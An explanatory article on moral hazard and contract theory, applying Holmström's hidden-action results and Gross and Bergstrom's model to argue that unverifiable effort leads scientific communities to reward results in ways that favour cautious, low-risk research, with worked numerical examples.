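# Moral hazard in rewarding scientists: why hidden effort and hidden risk favour cautious research

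## What is the problem of paying someone whose work cannot be seen?

In economics, moral hazard is a situation in which one party's choice affects an outcome and the party who pays cannot check that choice. The standard example is insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to take care, and the insurer can see the damage but not how the person drove. Firms have the same problem with managers, and clients with lawyers. In all these cases, economists call the party who sets the rewards the principal and the party who acts the agent, and they often call the problem "hidden action".

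*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) applies the theory to research. It treats the scientific community as the principal and the individual scientist as the agent, because the community sees publications but not the hours or the willingness to take risks behind them. Most of the paper's methods come from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to design rewards. Economists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s with managers, insurers and repairmen in mind.

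The principal may also be unable to see a fact about the agent. A driver who buys insurance knowing of a weak heart has a hidden type, while a driver who starts speeding after buying it takes a hidden action. Hart and Holmström's *The theory of contracts* separates the two problems by timing. If the agent already has relevant private information when the two sides agree terms, the problem is adverse selection. If both sides start out equally informed and the agent then does something unobserved, the problem is hidden action. Real cases mix the two, because poor results can come from a lack of talent as well as a lack of effort. The basic theory assumes that the principal fully knows the agent's abilities and tastes and is uncertain only about what the agent chooses to do.

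### Insurance against incentive

The difficulty would be slight if agents did not mind risk, but most people prefer a sure reward to a gamble with the same average. Economists call this risk aversion and model it with a utility function u(w) that flattens as the reward w grows, so that each extra unit of pay adds less utility than the one before. For example, someone with u(w) = √w who faces an even chance of 100 or nothing has an average utility of 5. A sure payment of 25 gives the same utility, so the gamble is worth only half its average of 50 to them.

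In the standard model, the principal is indifferent to risk. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize for Hart and Holmström, justifies this assumption by noting that the principal is often richer or better diversified than the agent. If so, the principal should bear all the risk. If effort were visible, the best arrangement would then be a flat wage for anyone who did the agreed work, whatever the result, because a bad result would be only bad luck. This is called the full-information benchmark.

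When the principal cannot see effort, a flat wage still insures the agent perfectly, but it fails because it pays an idle agent as much as a busy one. Pay has to vary with results to give the agent a reason to work. Results depend partly on luck, so even an agent who works hard must then bear some risk, which does no good in itself. An agent with other options will want higher average pay as compensation, so the principal ultimately bears the burden, as Holmström (2016) observes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The best contract gives up some insurance to provide some incentive, and the question is which results should earn bonuses and which should bring penalties.

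### Paying for news about effort

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the answer that later work builds on, starting from a formula of James Mirrlees. For a principal who is indifferent to risk, the best reward schedule satisfies, for every possible result x,

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_e(x, e) / f(x, e)

Here w(x) is the pay for result x, and u′(w) is the extra utility from one more unit of pay. Its reciprocal, 1/u′(w), is the money cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility. That cost rises with pay, so a larger right-hand side means a larger reward. λ (lambda) sets the general level of pay and comes from the requirement that the agent do at least as well here as elsewhere. μ (mu) comes from the requirement that the agent choose the intended effort, and it measures how strongly pay must depend on results. If μ were 0, every result would earn the same flat wage.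 Holmström proved that μ is greater than zero whenever the principal wants costly effort, and therefore that hidden effort leaves both parties worse off than visible effort would.

The last term depends on the ratio f_e(x, e)/f(x, e), where f(x, e) is the probability of result x when the agent puts in effort e, and f_e(x, e) is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. The ratio therefore measures the proportional change in the probability of x when effort rises slightly. Since probabilities must add up to one, extra effort cannot make every result likelier. The ratio is positive for some results, which earn a bonus over the flat wage, and negative for others, which bring a penalty.

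With only two choices, working and idling, the ratio becomes 1 − f_idle/f_work. The likelihood ratio, f_work/f_idle, is how many times more likely the result is if the agent works than if the agent idles. The result is evidence of work when the likelihood ratio is above one and of idling when it is below one. The principal pays more when the likelihood ratio is higher.

The best pay schedule can pay less for a more valuable result if that result is stronger evidence of idling. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives an example with three levels of output. A hard worker produces low, middling and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and an idler with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Low output is only slightly likelier from the idler, while middling output is four times likelier. The best schedule therefore pays least for middling output and a moderate amount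 for low output, even though the principal much prefers middling output. Holmström's own example was the insurance deductible. If careful driving changes the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, the insurer should charge the driver a fixed sum for any accident and cover the rest in full, because the size of the damage is not evidence of how carefully the person drove.

An additional signal is worth using to set pay only if it adds information about the worker's effort. Holmström showed that any signal that does so is worth using, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect. He and Steven Shavell reached this result in the same year, and economists now call it the informativeness principle.

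The principal designed the pay schedule so that the agent would work, and so already knows, in the model, that the agent did. A bad result therefore reveals nothing new about effort, and the penalty falls on someone who did what was asked. In his lecture, Holmström remarks on how surprising it is that the best contract nevertheless has the shape of a statistical test. The penalty is there to influence the agent's earlier choice. Stole points out that between the work and the result, both sides would gain by replacing the risky schedule with a flat sum, but an agent who expected this would not work in the first place. The schedule is therefore effective only if the principal can commit to it.

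Holmström calculated the loss from hidden effort for a repairman whose effort e sets the average time a machine runs before it breaks and lowers his utility by e². With visible effort, he gets a flat 1/4 and puts in effort 1. With hidden effort, the best schedule pays (1/4 + x/2)² for a machine that runs for time x, so he gets 1/16 if it breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts half a unit of time, and more if it runs longer. He then puts in effort of only 1/2. Joint welfare, which Holmström measures here as the principal's average return after pay plus half the repairman's utility, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The repairman now bears risk, and the machine still gets less care because inducing effort 1 would have meant putting even more risk on him.

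### The shortcut, and a way round it

A pay schedule implements an action if an agent facing it does best by choosing that action. Because the repairman can choose any level of effort, checking this means comparing the intended effort with infinitely many alternatives. The usual shortcut, the first-order approach, checks only that the agent would not gain from working slightly more or slightly less. Mirrlees showed that this shortcut can give the wrong contract, because an agent who would not gain from working five minutes less may still prefer to do no work at all.

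Mirrlees and William Rogerson found conditions under which the shortcut is valid. Better results must always be stronger evidence of effort (the monotone likelihood ratio property), and extra effort must improve the odds of good results at a diminishing rate. These conditions are so demanding that Hart and Holmström knew of no family of probability distributions that met both when output was simply effort plus luck. Ian Jewitt later found looser alternatives, which Stole lists. Gross and Bergstrom's model of science uses the shortcut for both effort and risk, and assumes that the conditions it needs hold.

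*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) avoids the shortcut by splitting the problem in two. It first finds the cheapest payment schedule that would lead the agent to choose each action, then compares the actions, taking those costs into account. The first step is easier if one chooses the utility the agent gets from each result rather than the payment. The constraints on the agent's behaviour are then linear and the cost is convex, so the problem has a single minimum that standard methods can find. The method assumes that the agent's attitude to gambles over money does not depend on how hard the agent is working, as most of the literature does anyway.

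### One project, worked through

With their change of variable, we can solve a small case by hand. A project succeeds with probability p if the agent works, and never if the agent idles. Working lowers the agent's utility by c, and pay of w adds √w. A working agent produces s on average, and all output goes back to agents as pay, so average pay is also s. The only remaining choice is how to divide s between those who succeed and those who fail.

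Let a be the utility of the pay after success and b the utility of the pay after failure. An agent who works expects pa + (1 − p)b − c. An idler fails for certain and gets b. Working is at least as good as idling when

p(a − b) ≥ c, or a − b ≥ c/p.

So the utility gap between success and failure must be at least c/p. The best schedule sets it at exactly c/p, because a wider gap would only add risk.

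The budget supplies the rest. Since pay is the square of utility, pa² + (1 − p)b² = s. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and two values a distance c/p apart, occurring with chances p and 1 − p, have variance p(1 − p)(c/p)², or c²(1 − p)/p. The agent's average utility from pay is therefore √(s − c²(1 − p)/p). Subtract the cost of working, and the payoff is

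√(s − c²(1 − p)/p) − c with hidden effort, and √s − c with visible effort.

The whole damage sits in the term c²(1 − p)/p, which is the variance the agent has to put up with.

Take p = 0.9, s = 0.9 and c = 0.4, so that a success is worth 1. With visible effort everyone who works receives 0.9 and has a payoff of 0.549. With hidden effort a success earns 0.968 and a failure 0.291, and the payoff is 0.539. That is a loss of under 2 per cent. Keep the same average output and the same cost of working, but let success become rarer and correspondingly more valuable, and the loss grows quickly:

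| Chance of success if the agent works | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Payoff, hidden effort | Payoff, visible effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.968 | 0.291 | 0.539 | 0.549 |
| 0.5 | 1.588 | 0.212 | 0.460 | 0.549 |
| 0.25 | 3.415 | 0.062 | 0.248 | 0.549 |

When the chance of success is one in four, the agent has lost more than half the payoff, even though the work is no harder and the average output is no smaller. Below a chance of about 0.18, no payment schedule makes the work worthwhile, because even if failures earn nothing, an average of 0.9 per agent cannot fund a big enough prize for success.

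Holmström's rule explains the pattern. At p = 0.9 an idler is ten times as likely to fail as a worker, so failure is strong evidence of idleness, and a penalty for failure seldom falls on anyone who worked. At p = 0.25 a worker fails three times in four, so an idler is only a third more likely to fail, and the penalty falls mostly on people who did their job. The wage schedule fits the rule exactly. For √w the left-hand side, 1/u′(w), is 2√w, and at p = 0.9 the two constants are λ = 1.879 and μ = 0.089. The news term is 1 for success and −9 for failure, so the right-hand side is 1.967 for success and 1.079 for failure. These are twice the square roots of the wages, 0.968 and 0.291. At p = 0.25 the news term for failure shrinks to −1/3, and μ has to rise to 2.4 to compensate.

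### When the problem goes away

Hidden action does no harm if luck plays no part, because the principal can then infer the effort from the result. It also does no harm if some results can only come from idleness, because the principal can punish those results severely without ever punishing someone who worked. The principal cannot do this in the project above, because someone who works can still fail.

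The remaining way to avoid the problem is for the agent to be risk neutral, valuing pay at face value so that u(w) = w. The principal can then give the agent the whole output, which at p = 0.9 is 1 after a success and nothing after a failure. Working yields 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average and idling yields nothing, so the agent works. A flat wage for visible effort would also have given 0.5. Working yields the same average at p = 0.25, where a success is worth 3.6. A principal who wants a share can charge a fixed fee beforehand, which does not change the agent's reason to work. The Academy calls this a franchise contract and notes that the agent must have enough money to pay the fee.

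Letting the risk-averse agent keep the whole output would also get them to work, but their payoff would be lower than under the best schedule. With square-root utility, it would be 0.5 instead of 0.539 at p = 0.9, and 0.074 instead of 0.248 at p = 0.25.

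## Why are scientists rewarded for results rather than for effort or daring?

The theory of hidden action applies to scientists only if the people who reward them cannot pay for effort and daring directly. If they could, a flat wage would be best, as in the full-information benchmark. Economists have argued for more than sixty years that direct payment is not possible, an argument they first made about inventors.

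### The insurance that inventors cannot buy

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, expected competitive markets to put too little money into invention, partly because invention is risky and inventors have no good way to pass the risk on. In an ideal economy, people could insure against any event and would take on every project that was worthwhile on average. Actual insurers offer much less cover because of what Arrow called the "moral factor", another name for moral hazard. A fire insurer, for example, will not cover goods for more than their value, since the owner would then gain from a fire.

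Research is even harder to insure. Success depends on both chance and the inventor's decisions, and Arrow thought the two could not be separated. Insurance against failure would therefore greatly weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. The American military instead paid contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, which protected them from risk but gave them little reason to economise. Arrow still thought this arrangement hard to avoid, because payment by results would have exposed inventors to risks they could only partly insure.

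He also noticed that most basic research was done outside industry, much of it in universities, where the same people teach and do research. He called this pairing "something of a lucky accident" from the economy's point of view. Later economists made more of the remark than he did.

### Being first, and a salary besides

Sociologists approached the same question through scientists' quarrels over credit. From 1957 onwards, Robert Merton argued that recognition by other scientists is a main reason for doing research, and he tried to explain why scientists care so much about who made a discovery first. In his view, crediting the wrong person does not reduce knowledge, but science as an institution would suffer if this kept happening, though he did not make clear how.

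Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave an economic answer in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). According to *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996), which restates their argument, nobody can publicly monitor a scientist's effort or good intentions. If the community paid for effort, a scientist could slack and say the work had been hard, and no one could refute it. But once a scientist publishes a discovery, other scientists can examine it, so the community can reward it with raises, grants, prizes and esteem. The rule of priority, which credits whoever publishes first, also gets scientists to share what they find, since they cannot claim a discovery without disclosing it.

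The rule gives little to those who come second. Once the winner has published, the losers could copy the result and claim to have reached it independently, so the community cannot easily tell how close they were. The race to be first can be intense. Stephan and Levin report in *Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in Science* that during the race for superconductivity, scientists at Bellcore, a telephone research company, had someone drive their manuscript to the journal because overnight delivery was too slow. In an interview with Anderson (2017), Paula Stephan, an economist of science, said that it is virtually impossible to monitor scientists, and that they work harder because they know others may be close to the same finding.

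If scientists were rewarded only for priority, they would bear all the risk of research. They could not borrow to get through lean years either, because a lender would face the same problem as an insurer. A borrower who slacked would be more likely to lose the race and default. Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that scientists must receive something whether or not they succeed. Arrow's lucky accident helps here, because a university can pay a fixed wage for teaching and add promotions, prizes and recognition for discoveries. Stephan and Levin likewise divide academic pay into a guaranteed part and a part that depends on priority.

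The best pay schedule for the worked project in the previous section has this shape, with a salary of 0.291 and a bonus of 0.677 when success is most likely. The theory is less clear about how large the salary should be. Barba Navaretti and colleagues hold that the efficient contract is close to a fixed fee when research is very risky or the researcher is very risk-averse. That is right if the principal accepts less effort because of the risk. If the principal insists on full effort, the salary has to shrink as success becomes rarer. In the worked project, it fell to 0.062 when only one attempt in four succeeded.

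Universities can also withdraw the fixed part of a scientist's pay. In many American "soft-money" posts, scientists' salaries come from grants they must win, and Stephan told Anderson that this shifts all the risk to the scientist. In the conclusion to their 1994 paper, Dasgupta and David grant that the norms of open science cannot allocate research effort optimally, but judge that these norms serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, within the resources that society provides.

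### Colleagues see the work, but strangers judge it

Gross and Bergstrom argue that tenure-track jobs and honours from learned societies depend on how a whole field regards a scientist's contributions. They accept that a head of department knows who is in the laboratory at weekends, and that colleagues know who has taken on a hard problem, but these people do not ultimately decide who gets these rewards. The members of a field work in many places and have neither the means nor, perhaps, the interest to watch one another. They read CVs, which list publications but not hours worked or bold projects that came to nothing.

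Contract theorists call a fact observable if someone involved can see it, and verifiable if that person can also prove it to whoever has to act on it, such as a court. Suppose a head of department knows that a colleague worked hard for three years on a brilliant idea that failed. She can say so in a letter of reference, but the hiring committee at another university cannot check it and knows that she may have reasons to be generous. An equally warm letter could describe someone who did very little. The effort is observable in her department but not verifiable outside it, and the theory requires only that effort be unverifiable.

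She could still reward the colleague herself, with a raise or a lighter teaching load. Gross and Bergstrom answer that supervisors in academic science mostly reward people according to their standing in the wider community, so these rewards reflect the community's judgement rather than the supervisors' own.

The career of Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to two of the Covid-19 vaccines, fits this description. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, recount that she submitted more than 20 grant applications and repeatedly failed to get funding. The University of Pennsylvania eventually took her off her faculty position, and in 1995 she accepted a lower post with no prospect of advancement. She was by all accounts determined, and recalled working on grant applications every night, but her university acted on the verdict of outside reviewers. The rejections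 may have reflected a problem she had not yet solved, the body's immune response to the molecule, and Franzoni and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers were simply too timid.

One case cannot show how often supervisors defer in this way. The premise is weaker where a department has its own money and posts to give and is willing to rely on its own judgement.

### Why nobody gives prizes for brave failures

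No written contract sets out how scientists earn prestige, but Gross and Bergstrom treat the community's customs as if they were a contract. By custom, a field gives more credit for a paper in a leading journal than for one in a minor journal, and little or none for an attempt that produced no paper. The field could in principle change the custom and give credit for bold failures too.

Suppose that out of 100 scientists, 45 work on safe projects that fail one time in ten, 45 work on bold projects that fail three times in four, and 10 do nothing. About 48 of them end up with no result, and about 34 of those 48 worked on bold projects. A field that looked at these figures might decide that failure is usually a sign of courage and start to reward it. But people who did no work could also collect the reward, so more people would stop working. The share of bold projects among the failures would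 then fall, which would weaken the reason for rewarding failure.

Asking scientists how bold their projects were does not help. An idle scientist loses nothing by choosing the most daring project available, because he will have no result in any case and failure on a daring project is unsurprising. The excuse that a project was daring is therefore most useful to the people the community least wants to reward. Barba Navaretti and colleagues write that a scientist who fails at a difficult problem may get sympathy, but not admiration.

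### How much can proposals, notebooks and talks prove?

Scientists leave evidence of what they attempted, and grant proposals are the most detailed. A proposal describes the project before anyone knows the result, so its author cannot later present a dull idea as a daring one. Reviewers often see the risk. One reviewer of a 2007 proposal by Karikó commented that some of the experiments would very likely not work. But reviewers also disagree, and while two called that proposal novel, the third complained of a relative lack of novelty. Franzoni and colleagues note that risk remains ill-defined and hard to measure, and that reviewers agree little even about ordinary proposals. Most researchers who try to measure risk work from published papers, for example by checking whether a paper reports a link between chemicals that nobody had studied before. This misses the bold projects that never became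 papers.

Proposals are also poor evidence of effort, because most of the work is still to come. Funders partly make up for this by asking for preliminary data. Stephan recalled a saying at one of the US National Institutes of Health, "no crystal, no grant", meaning that applicants had to have the crystal before applying. Preliminary data show that the applicant has done some work, but also that the project is likely to succeed, so a funder who insists on them turns away the riskiest ideas.

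Like a proposal, a preregistration (a public, dated plan for a study) shows how ambitious the question was, but not how well the scientist pursued it. Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in advance, go further. Laboratory notebooks are better evidence of effort because they record which experiments someone ran and when. But only a specialist can judge whether the experiments were sensible, and a mathematician may have nothing comparable to show.

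Scientists also learn about each other's work through talks and gossip. Barba Navaretti and colleagues concede that even half-finished work becomes known if the scientist already has an established record. They cite the biologist Peter Medawar, who was confident that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling. But Pauling was already famous, and an unknown postdoctoral researcher who came equally close would probably have got little credit.

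The theory depends more on whether others can see a scientist's effort than on whether they can see the risk. Gross and Bergstrom find that if the community could see effort but not risk, it could pay a flat wage and lose nothing. In their model a risky project is no more burdensome than a safe one, so a scientist on a flat wage has no reason to avoid it. Evidence that outsiders can tell who worked would therefore rebut their argument, but evidence that reviewers can recognise a bold proposal would not.

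Imperfect evidence of effort could be enough. In the worked project, the success rate is one in four, average pay is 0.9 and the cost of working is 0.4. Suppose an inspection exposes an idler with probability q and never mistakes someone who worked for an idler, and an exposed idler gets nothing. A flat wage of 0.9 has a utility of 0.949, so working gives 0.949 − 0.4 = 0.549 and idling gives (1 − q) × 0.949. Working is at least as good as idling once q reaches about 0.42, so an inspection that exposes 42% of idlers would remove the whole loss from hidden effort. Even one that exposes only 20% would raise the scientist's payoff from 0.248 to 0.391, because the best schedule could then pay 0.239 after a failure instead of 0.062.

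The premise therefore requires outsiders to be nearly unable to verify effort, or to find it too expensive to try, which is more than effort being hard to see. The main defence is that scientists seldom choose between full effort and none. Someone who works at half strength can still fill a notebook, give a talk and write a competent proposal. An inspector would have to judge the quality of the thinking, and could easily accuse an honest worker. The evidence scientists leave behind can expose someone who did nothing, but it is much less useful for catching someone who did just enough to look busy.

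### Where the work is in plain view

Gross and Bergstrom limit their model to people who work alone or in small teams, on projects that take from a few months to at most one career. They exclude space exploration and high-energy physics, where coordinating a huge team makes its effort visible to the rest of the field. If a probe is lost on the way to its target, other scientists still know that the engineers built it, so the field can reward the attempt. Individual effort may still be hidden within the team, though. Outsiders can see that a collaboration of hundreds worked hard without knowing which members did, so a young physicist who leaves it still depends on colleagues to vouch for their contribution.

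Companies that direct their research closely are another exception, because the manager who sets the pay also assigns the projects, knows how risky they are, and sees much of the work. No outsider has to be convinced of the risk or the effort. The exception is only partial, since firms had long struggled, as Arrow observed, to get efficient work out of their own research departments.

Close supervision also has drawbacks. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, his RAND colleague Charles Hitch compared two ways of buying military aircraft. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps held competitions in which companies built prototypes with their own money. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, and no company could take that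 risk. The Air Force instead chose a winner from drawings and paid its costs. Because no rival was left to keep the company working hard, the Air Force had to control development more closely than Hitch thought normal in business management. He considered the resulting inefficiencies serious and did not think economists had yet found a practical alternative.

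## Why do rewards for hard work discourage risky projects?

Because outsiders cannot verify effort, scientists who fail have to earn less than scientists who succeed. On a risky project, that penalty falls mostly on people who worked hard. A scientific community that looks after its members therefore has a reason to steer them away from risky projects, even when those projects would produce more knowledge.

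### Two projects

Suppose a scientist can work on either of two projects, and working on either lowers their utility by 0.4. The safe project succeeds nine times in ten and a success is worth 1, so it yields 0.9 on average. The risky project succeeds three times in ten, but a success is worth 4, so it yields 1.2. Everything else is the same as in the one-project example. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model.

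| Project | Chance of success | Average output | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Payoff, visible effort | Payoff, hidden effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.968 | 0.291 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Risky | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.395 | 0.259 | 0.695 | 0.509 |

Scientists are better off on the risky project when effort is visible, but on the safe one when effort is hidden. The last column comes from the earlier formula, √(s − c²(1 − p)/p) − c, where s is average output, p the chance of success and c the cost of working. The risky project adds 0.3 to average output but 0.356 to the variance that the formula subtracts. A community that sets its own rewards will therefore choose the safe project, and average output will be 0.9 per scientist instead of 1.2.

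A bigger prize for risky successes would not help. The prize for them is already more than three times the prize for safe ones, and raising it further would only widen the gap between lucky and unlucky scientists.

Whether hidden effort makes the safe project better depends on c, which measures how much a scientist would rather do nothing. The extra variance is (7/3 − 1/9)c², or (20/9)c², which equals the extra output of 0.3 when c is about 0.367. Below that value, a small gap in pay is enough to keep people working, and the risky project is better for scientists even with hidden effort, while above it the safe project is better. The conflict should therefore be mildest among people who would do the research for its own sake.

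In this example, the bias against the risky project comes entirely from hidden effort. The two projects take equal effort, and scientists are not averse to scientific risk itself, only to livelihood risk, the uncertainty in their own pay. The community cannot see which project a scientist chose, but this does not cause the bias. A success worth 4 can only come from the risky project, so a community that wanted risky work could ensure that nobody chose the safe project by paying no more for a success worth 1 than for a failure.

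Real results reveal less about a project, because a bold project often ends in a routine paper and a reader of that paper cannot tell how bold the project was. To account for this, the model has to let one project lead to results of many different values.

### The Gross–Bergstrom model

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist chooses a project's scientific risk r and an effort level e, both from 0 to 1. The risk r is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even at full effort. Effort carries a disutility c(e), which rises faster the harder the scientist already works, but risk carries none of its own. If riskier projects also took more work, the conflict between rewarding effort and encouraging risk would be worse.

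The project then produces a result of value v. Unpublishable results have value zero, so there is some chance that v = 0, while publishable results take a range of positive values. Zero effort always gives v = 0, and more effort raises the chance of reaching any given value. More risk raises both the chance of an unpublishable result and the average value of published results. Average output, s(r, e), rises with risk up to some level and then falls, because beyond that level the extra failures lower the average more than the better papers raise it.

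The community's reward tradition is a schedule w(v), which gives the reward for a result of value v. A scientist's payoff is

π = E[u(w(v))] − c(e),

where E stands for the average over all the results the project might have. The community looks for the schedule and the action that make this payoff as large as possible, under four constraints.

Average pay cannot exceed B(s), the jobs, money and prestige that society provides, which grow with total output. A more valuable result cannot earn less than a less valuable one. Without this monotonicity constraint, a scientist might do better to leave a dull result unpublished. The effort constraint, ∂π/∂e = 0, means that a scientist cannot gain by working slightly more or less than intended. The risk constraint, ∂π/∂r = 0, is the same condition for risk.

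In most applications of the theory, the principal is an employer who keeps whatever the agent does not receive. Gross and Bergstrom instead treat the community as the principal and assume that it wants the best for its members, so it has no separate interest. If it settles for less output than it could get, it does so for the scientists' sake. Individual scientists still need incentives, because each one contributes too little to total output to affect the resources that society provides.

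The model also assumes that all scientists are alike and that each attempts one project. Scientists could leave for another job, but this does not affect the result because the model assumes that science offers at least one action attractive enough to keep them.

In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry, director of strategy at the Research on Research Institute, questions giving unpublishable results a value of zero. He argues that a null result has value because other scientists who never hear of it may repeat the work, but he accepts that null results rarely reach print, since journals and employers do not reward them. What a null result reveals about the scientist matters more to the theory than its value to science. A scientist who did no work can easily have nothing to report, but cannot produce a careful null result. If the field routinely published and credited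 such results, a failed bold project would no longer look like idleness. As long as most null results stay unpublished, a lump at zero fairly describes what the field sees.

### What having nothing to show says about a scientist

With two hidden choices, Holmström's rule has two evidence terms:

1/u′(w(v)) = λ + μ_e · f_e/f + μ_r · f_r/f

The ratio f_r/f measures how strongly a result is evidence about risk, just as f_e/f does for effort. The multipliers μ_e and μ_r measure how strongly pay has to depend on each kind of evidence. The general level of pay, λ, now depends on the budget. Gross and Bergstrom write the same condition with different symbols.

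By definition, effort makes an empty result less likely and risk makes it more likely. A scientist with nothing publishable is therefore more likely to have taken a big risk and less likely to have worked hard. A dull paper is evidence of hard work on a safe project. Only a major paper is evidence of both effort and risk-taking.

A version with three possible results, again using illustrative numbers, shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. A scientist either works, at a cost of 0.4, or idles and produces nothing. Working on a project of risk r produces nothing with probability r, an ordinary paper worth 1 with probability (1 − r)², and a major paper worth 6 with probability r(1 − r). Average output peaks at 1.8, when r = 0.4.

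Let d₁ be the extra utility from the reward for an ordinary paper, compared with the reward for no paper, and d₂ the extra utility for a major paper. The scientist will work if the average bonus covers the cost:

(1 − r)² d₁ + r(1 − r) d₂ = 0.4

A little more risk removes ordinary papers at the rate 2(1 − r) and adds major ones at the rate 1 − 2r. The scientist will choose the intended risk if the gains and losses balance:

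(1 − 2r) d₂ = 2(1 − r) d₁

If every paper earned the same bonus, any increase in the chance of failure would leave scientists worse off, so they would all choose the safest project available (r = 0). To persuade them to take the risk that maximises output, r = 0.4, the community has to make the bonus for a major paper six times the bonus for an ordinary one.

Solving the two equations gives d₁ = 0.4(1 − 2r)/(1 − r)² and d₂ = 0.8/(1 − r). The variance of the scientist's utility from pay is then 0.16 × (1/(1 − r)² − 1), which rises steeply with r, and the payoff is the square root of output minus this variance, less 0.4. The payoff is highest at a risk of about 0.305, well below 0.4. The formula for the best schedule, which has λ = 2.517, μ_e = 0.855 and μ_r = 0.351, breaks down as follows:

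| Result | Probability | Effort term | Risk term | Total, including λ | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.305 | −1.951 | +1.151 | 1.717 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary paper | 0.483 | +0.855 | −1.009 | 2.363 | 1.396 |
| Major paper | 0.212 | +0.855 | +0.646 | 4.018 | 4.037 |

For a scientist with nothing to show, the evidence about effort lowers the total by 1.951 and the evidence about risk raises it by 1.151. An empty result is stronger evidence of risk-taking here than a major paper is. If the community only had to encourage risk-taking, it would have reason to treat failure generously, but it also has to discourage idleness.

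The same trade-off arises outside science. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models an agent who secretly chooses between a risky and a safe way of working. The principal does not penalize breakdowns as long as the risky way is better.

### Why the chosen risk is always too low

Gross and Bergstrom prove that the community chooses too little risk in a version of the model where effort changes only how often scientists publish. With effort e and risk r, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the quality of the paper depends on risk alone. Someone who works half as hard at the same level of risk therefore publishes half as often but writes papers just as good. The example with three results also works this way.

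The proof first shows that both multipliers, μ_r and μ_e, are positive. Because effort does not affect quality, every paper is equally strong evidence of effort. If μ_r were zero, all papers would therefore earn the same reward, and scientists would choose the safest project. To get them to take any risk, the community has to reward better papers more, and only evidence of risk can justify the difference. Better papers are stronger evidence of risk, so μ_r must be positive. But the risk term alone would reward scientists with no result more than scientists with dull papers. The monotonicity constraint rules this out, so μ_e must be positive too.

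By the next lemma, the total wage bill rises if scientists take slightly more risk than the schedule implements. The three-result example shows why. A schedule that implements the output-maximising risk of 0.40 pays 0.691 to a scientist who produces nothing, 1.109 for an ordinary paper and 4.685 for a major one. If 10,000 scientists raise their risk to 0.41, about 100 more of them end up with nothing, 120 fewer have an ordinary paper and 20 more have a major paper.

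Output does not change, because the 120 lost papers were worth 1 each and the 20 new ones are worth 6 each. The scientists' total utility from pay does not change either. The three rewards have utilities of 0.831, 1.053 and 2.164, and the gains and losses must cancel, since otherwise scientists would not have chosen 0.40. But the wage bill rises by about 30 units, because the extra risk moves people from the middle of the pay scale to its two ends. Each extra unit of utility costs more than the last, so the same total utility costs more when it is spread less evenly.

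Reversing the example gives the main result. If the 10,000 scientists lower their risk from 0.40 to 0.39, output and utility again stay about the same, but the community has some 30 units of pay left over. Sharing these out makes scientists better off, so 0.40 cannot be the risk that suits them best. Gross and Bergstrom prove the lemma for any utility function that flattens as pay grows and for papers of any value. They divide papers at a certain value, above which extra risk makes papers more common and below which it makes them rarer. For both groups, they then use the fact that each extra unit of utility takes more pay than the last.

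There is a second cost. To make scientists want a higher risk, the community has to make the schedule steeper, with more of the pay reserved for the best papers, and a steeper schedule means more livelihood risk for everyone. The envelope theorem, a standard result about how the best achievable payoff responds to a small change, combines the two costs. At the risk the community prefers,

B′(s) · ∂s/∂r = ∂W/∂r − μ_r · ∂²U/∂r²

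Here W is the average wage and U the average utility from pay, both with the schedule held fixed. The left-hand side is the extra resources society would provide if scientists took slightly more risk. The first term on the right is the rise in the wage bill, which is positive by the lemma. The second is the cost of the steeper schedule. It cannot be negative, because μ_r is positive and ∂²U/∂r² cannot be positive at the risk scientists choose as best for themselves.

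In this version of the model, slightly more risk does not weaken the incentive to work. That incentive is the gap between the average reward for a full-effort project and the reward for producing nothing. When a scientist has already chosen the risk that maximizes this average under the schedule, a slight increase in risk leaves the average unchanged, so the gap stays the same.

Both sides of the equation are therefore positive, so output would still rise if scientists took more risk than the community prefers. Since output has a single peak, the preferred risk must be below the level at which output peaks. In the three-result example, at a risk of 0.305, output would rise at a rate of 0.95 per unit of risk. The higher wage bill would offset 0.37 of this, and the steeper schedule would offset the remaining 0.58.

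The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In the example, risk falls by almost a quarter, but output falls only from 1.8 to 1.755 because output changes little near its peak. The proof also assumes that checking small changes in effort and risk is enough. This holds in the three-result example because a scientist who doesn't work gets the same reward whatever the project, and the payoff from working has a single peak as risk varies.

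Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports Bergstrom's summary of the result, which is that scientists who govern themselves will not choose the rewards that make science most efficient. The proof explains why that choice is right if judged by the scientists' own welfare.

### What changes if effort is visible

If the community can see effort but not risk, a flat wage removes the conflict, but it leaves scientists indifferent between risk levels, so they have no reason to choose the best one. Gross and Bergstrom address this in a footnote to an earlier version of their paper. The community can pay almost everything as a flat wage and mix in a small fraction of a schedule that rewards major discoveries. In the three-result example, a utility bonus of 0.01 for an ordinary paper and 0.06 for a major one is enough to make a risk of 0.4 the scientist's best choice. The added uncertainty lowers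 the payoff by only about 0.0002.

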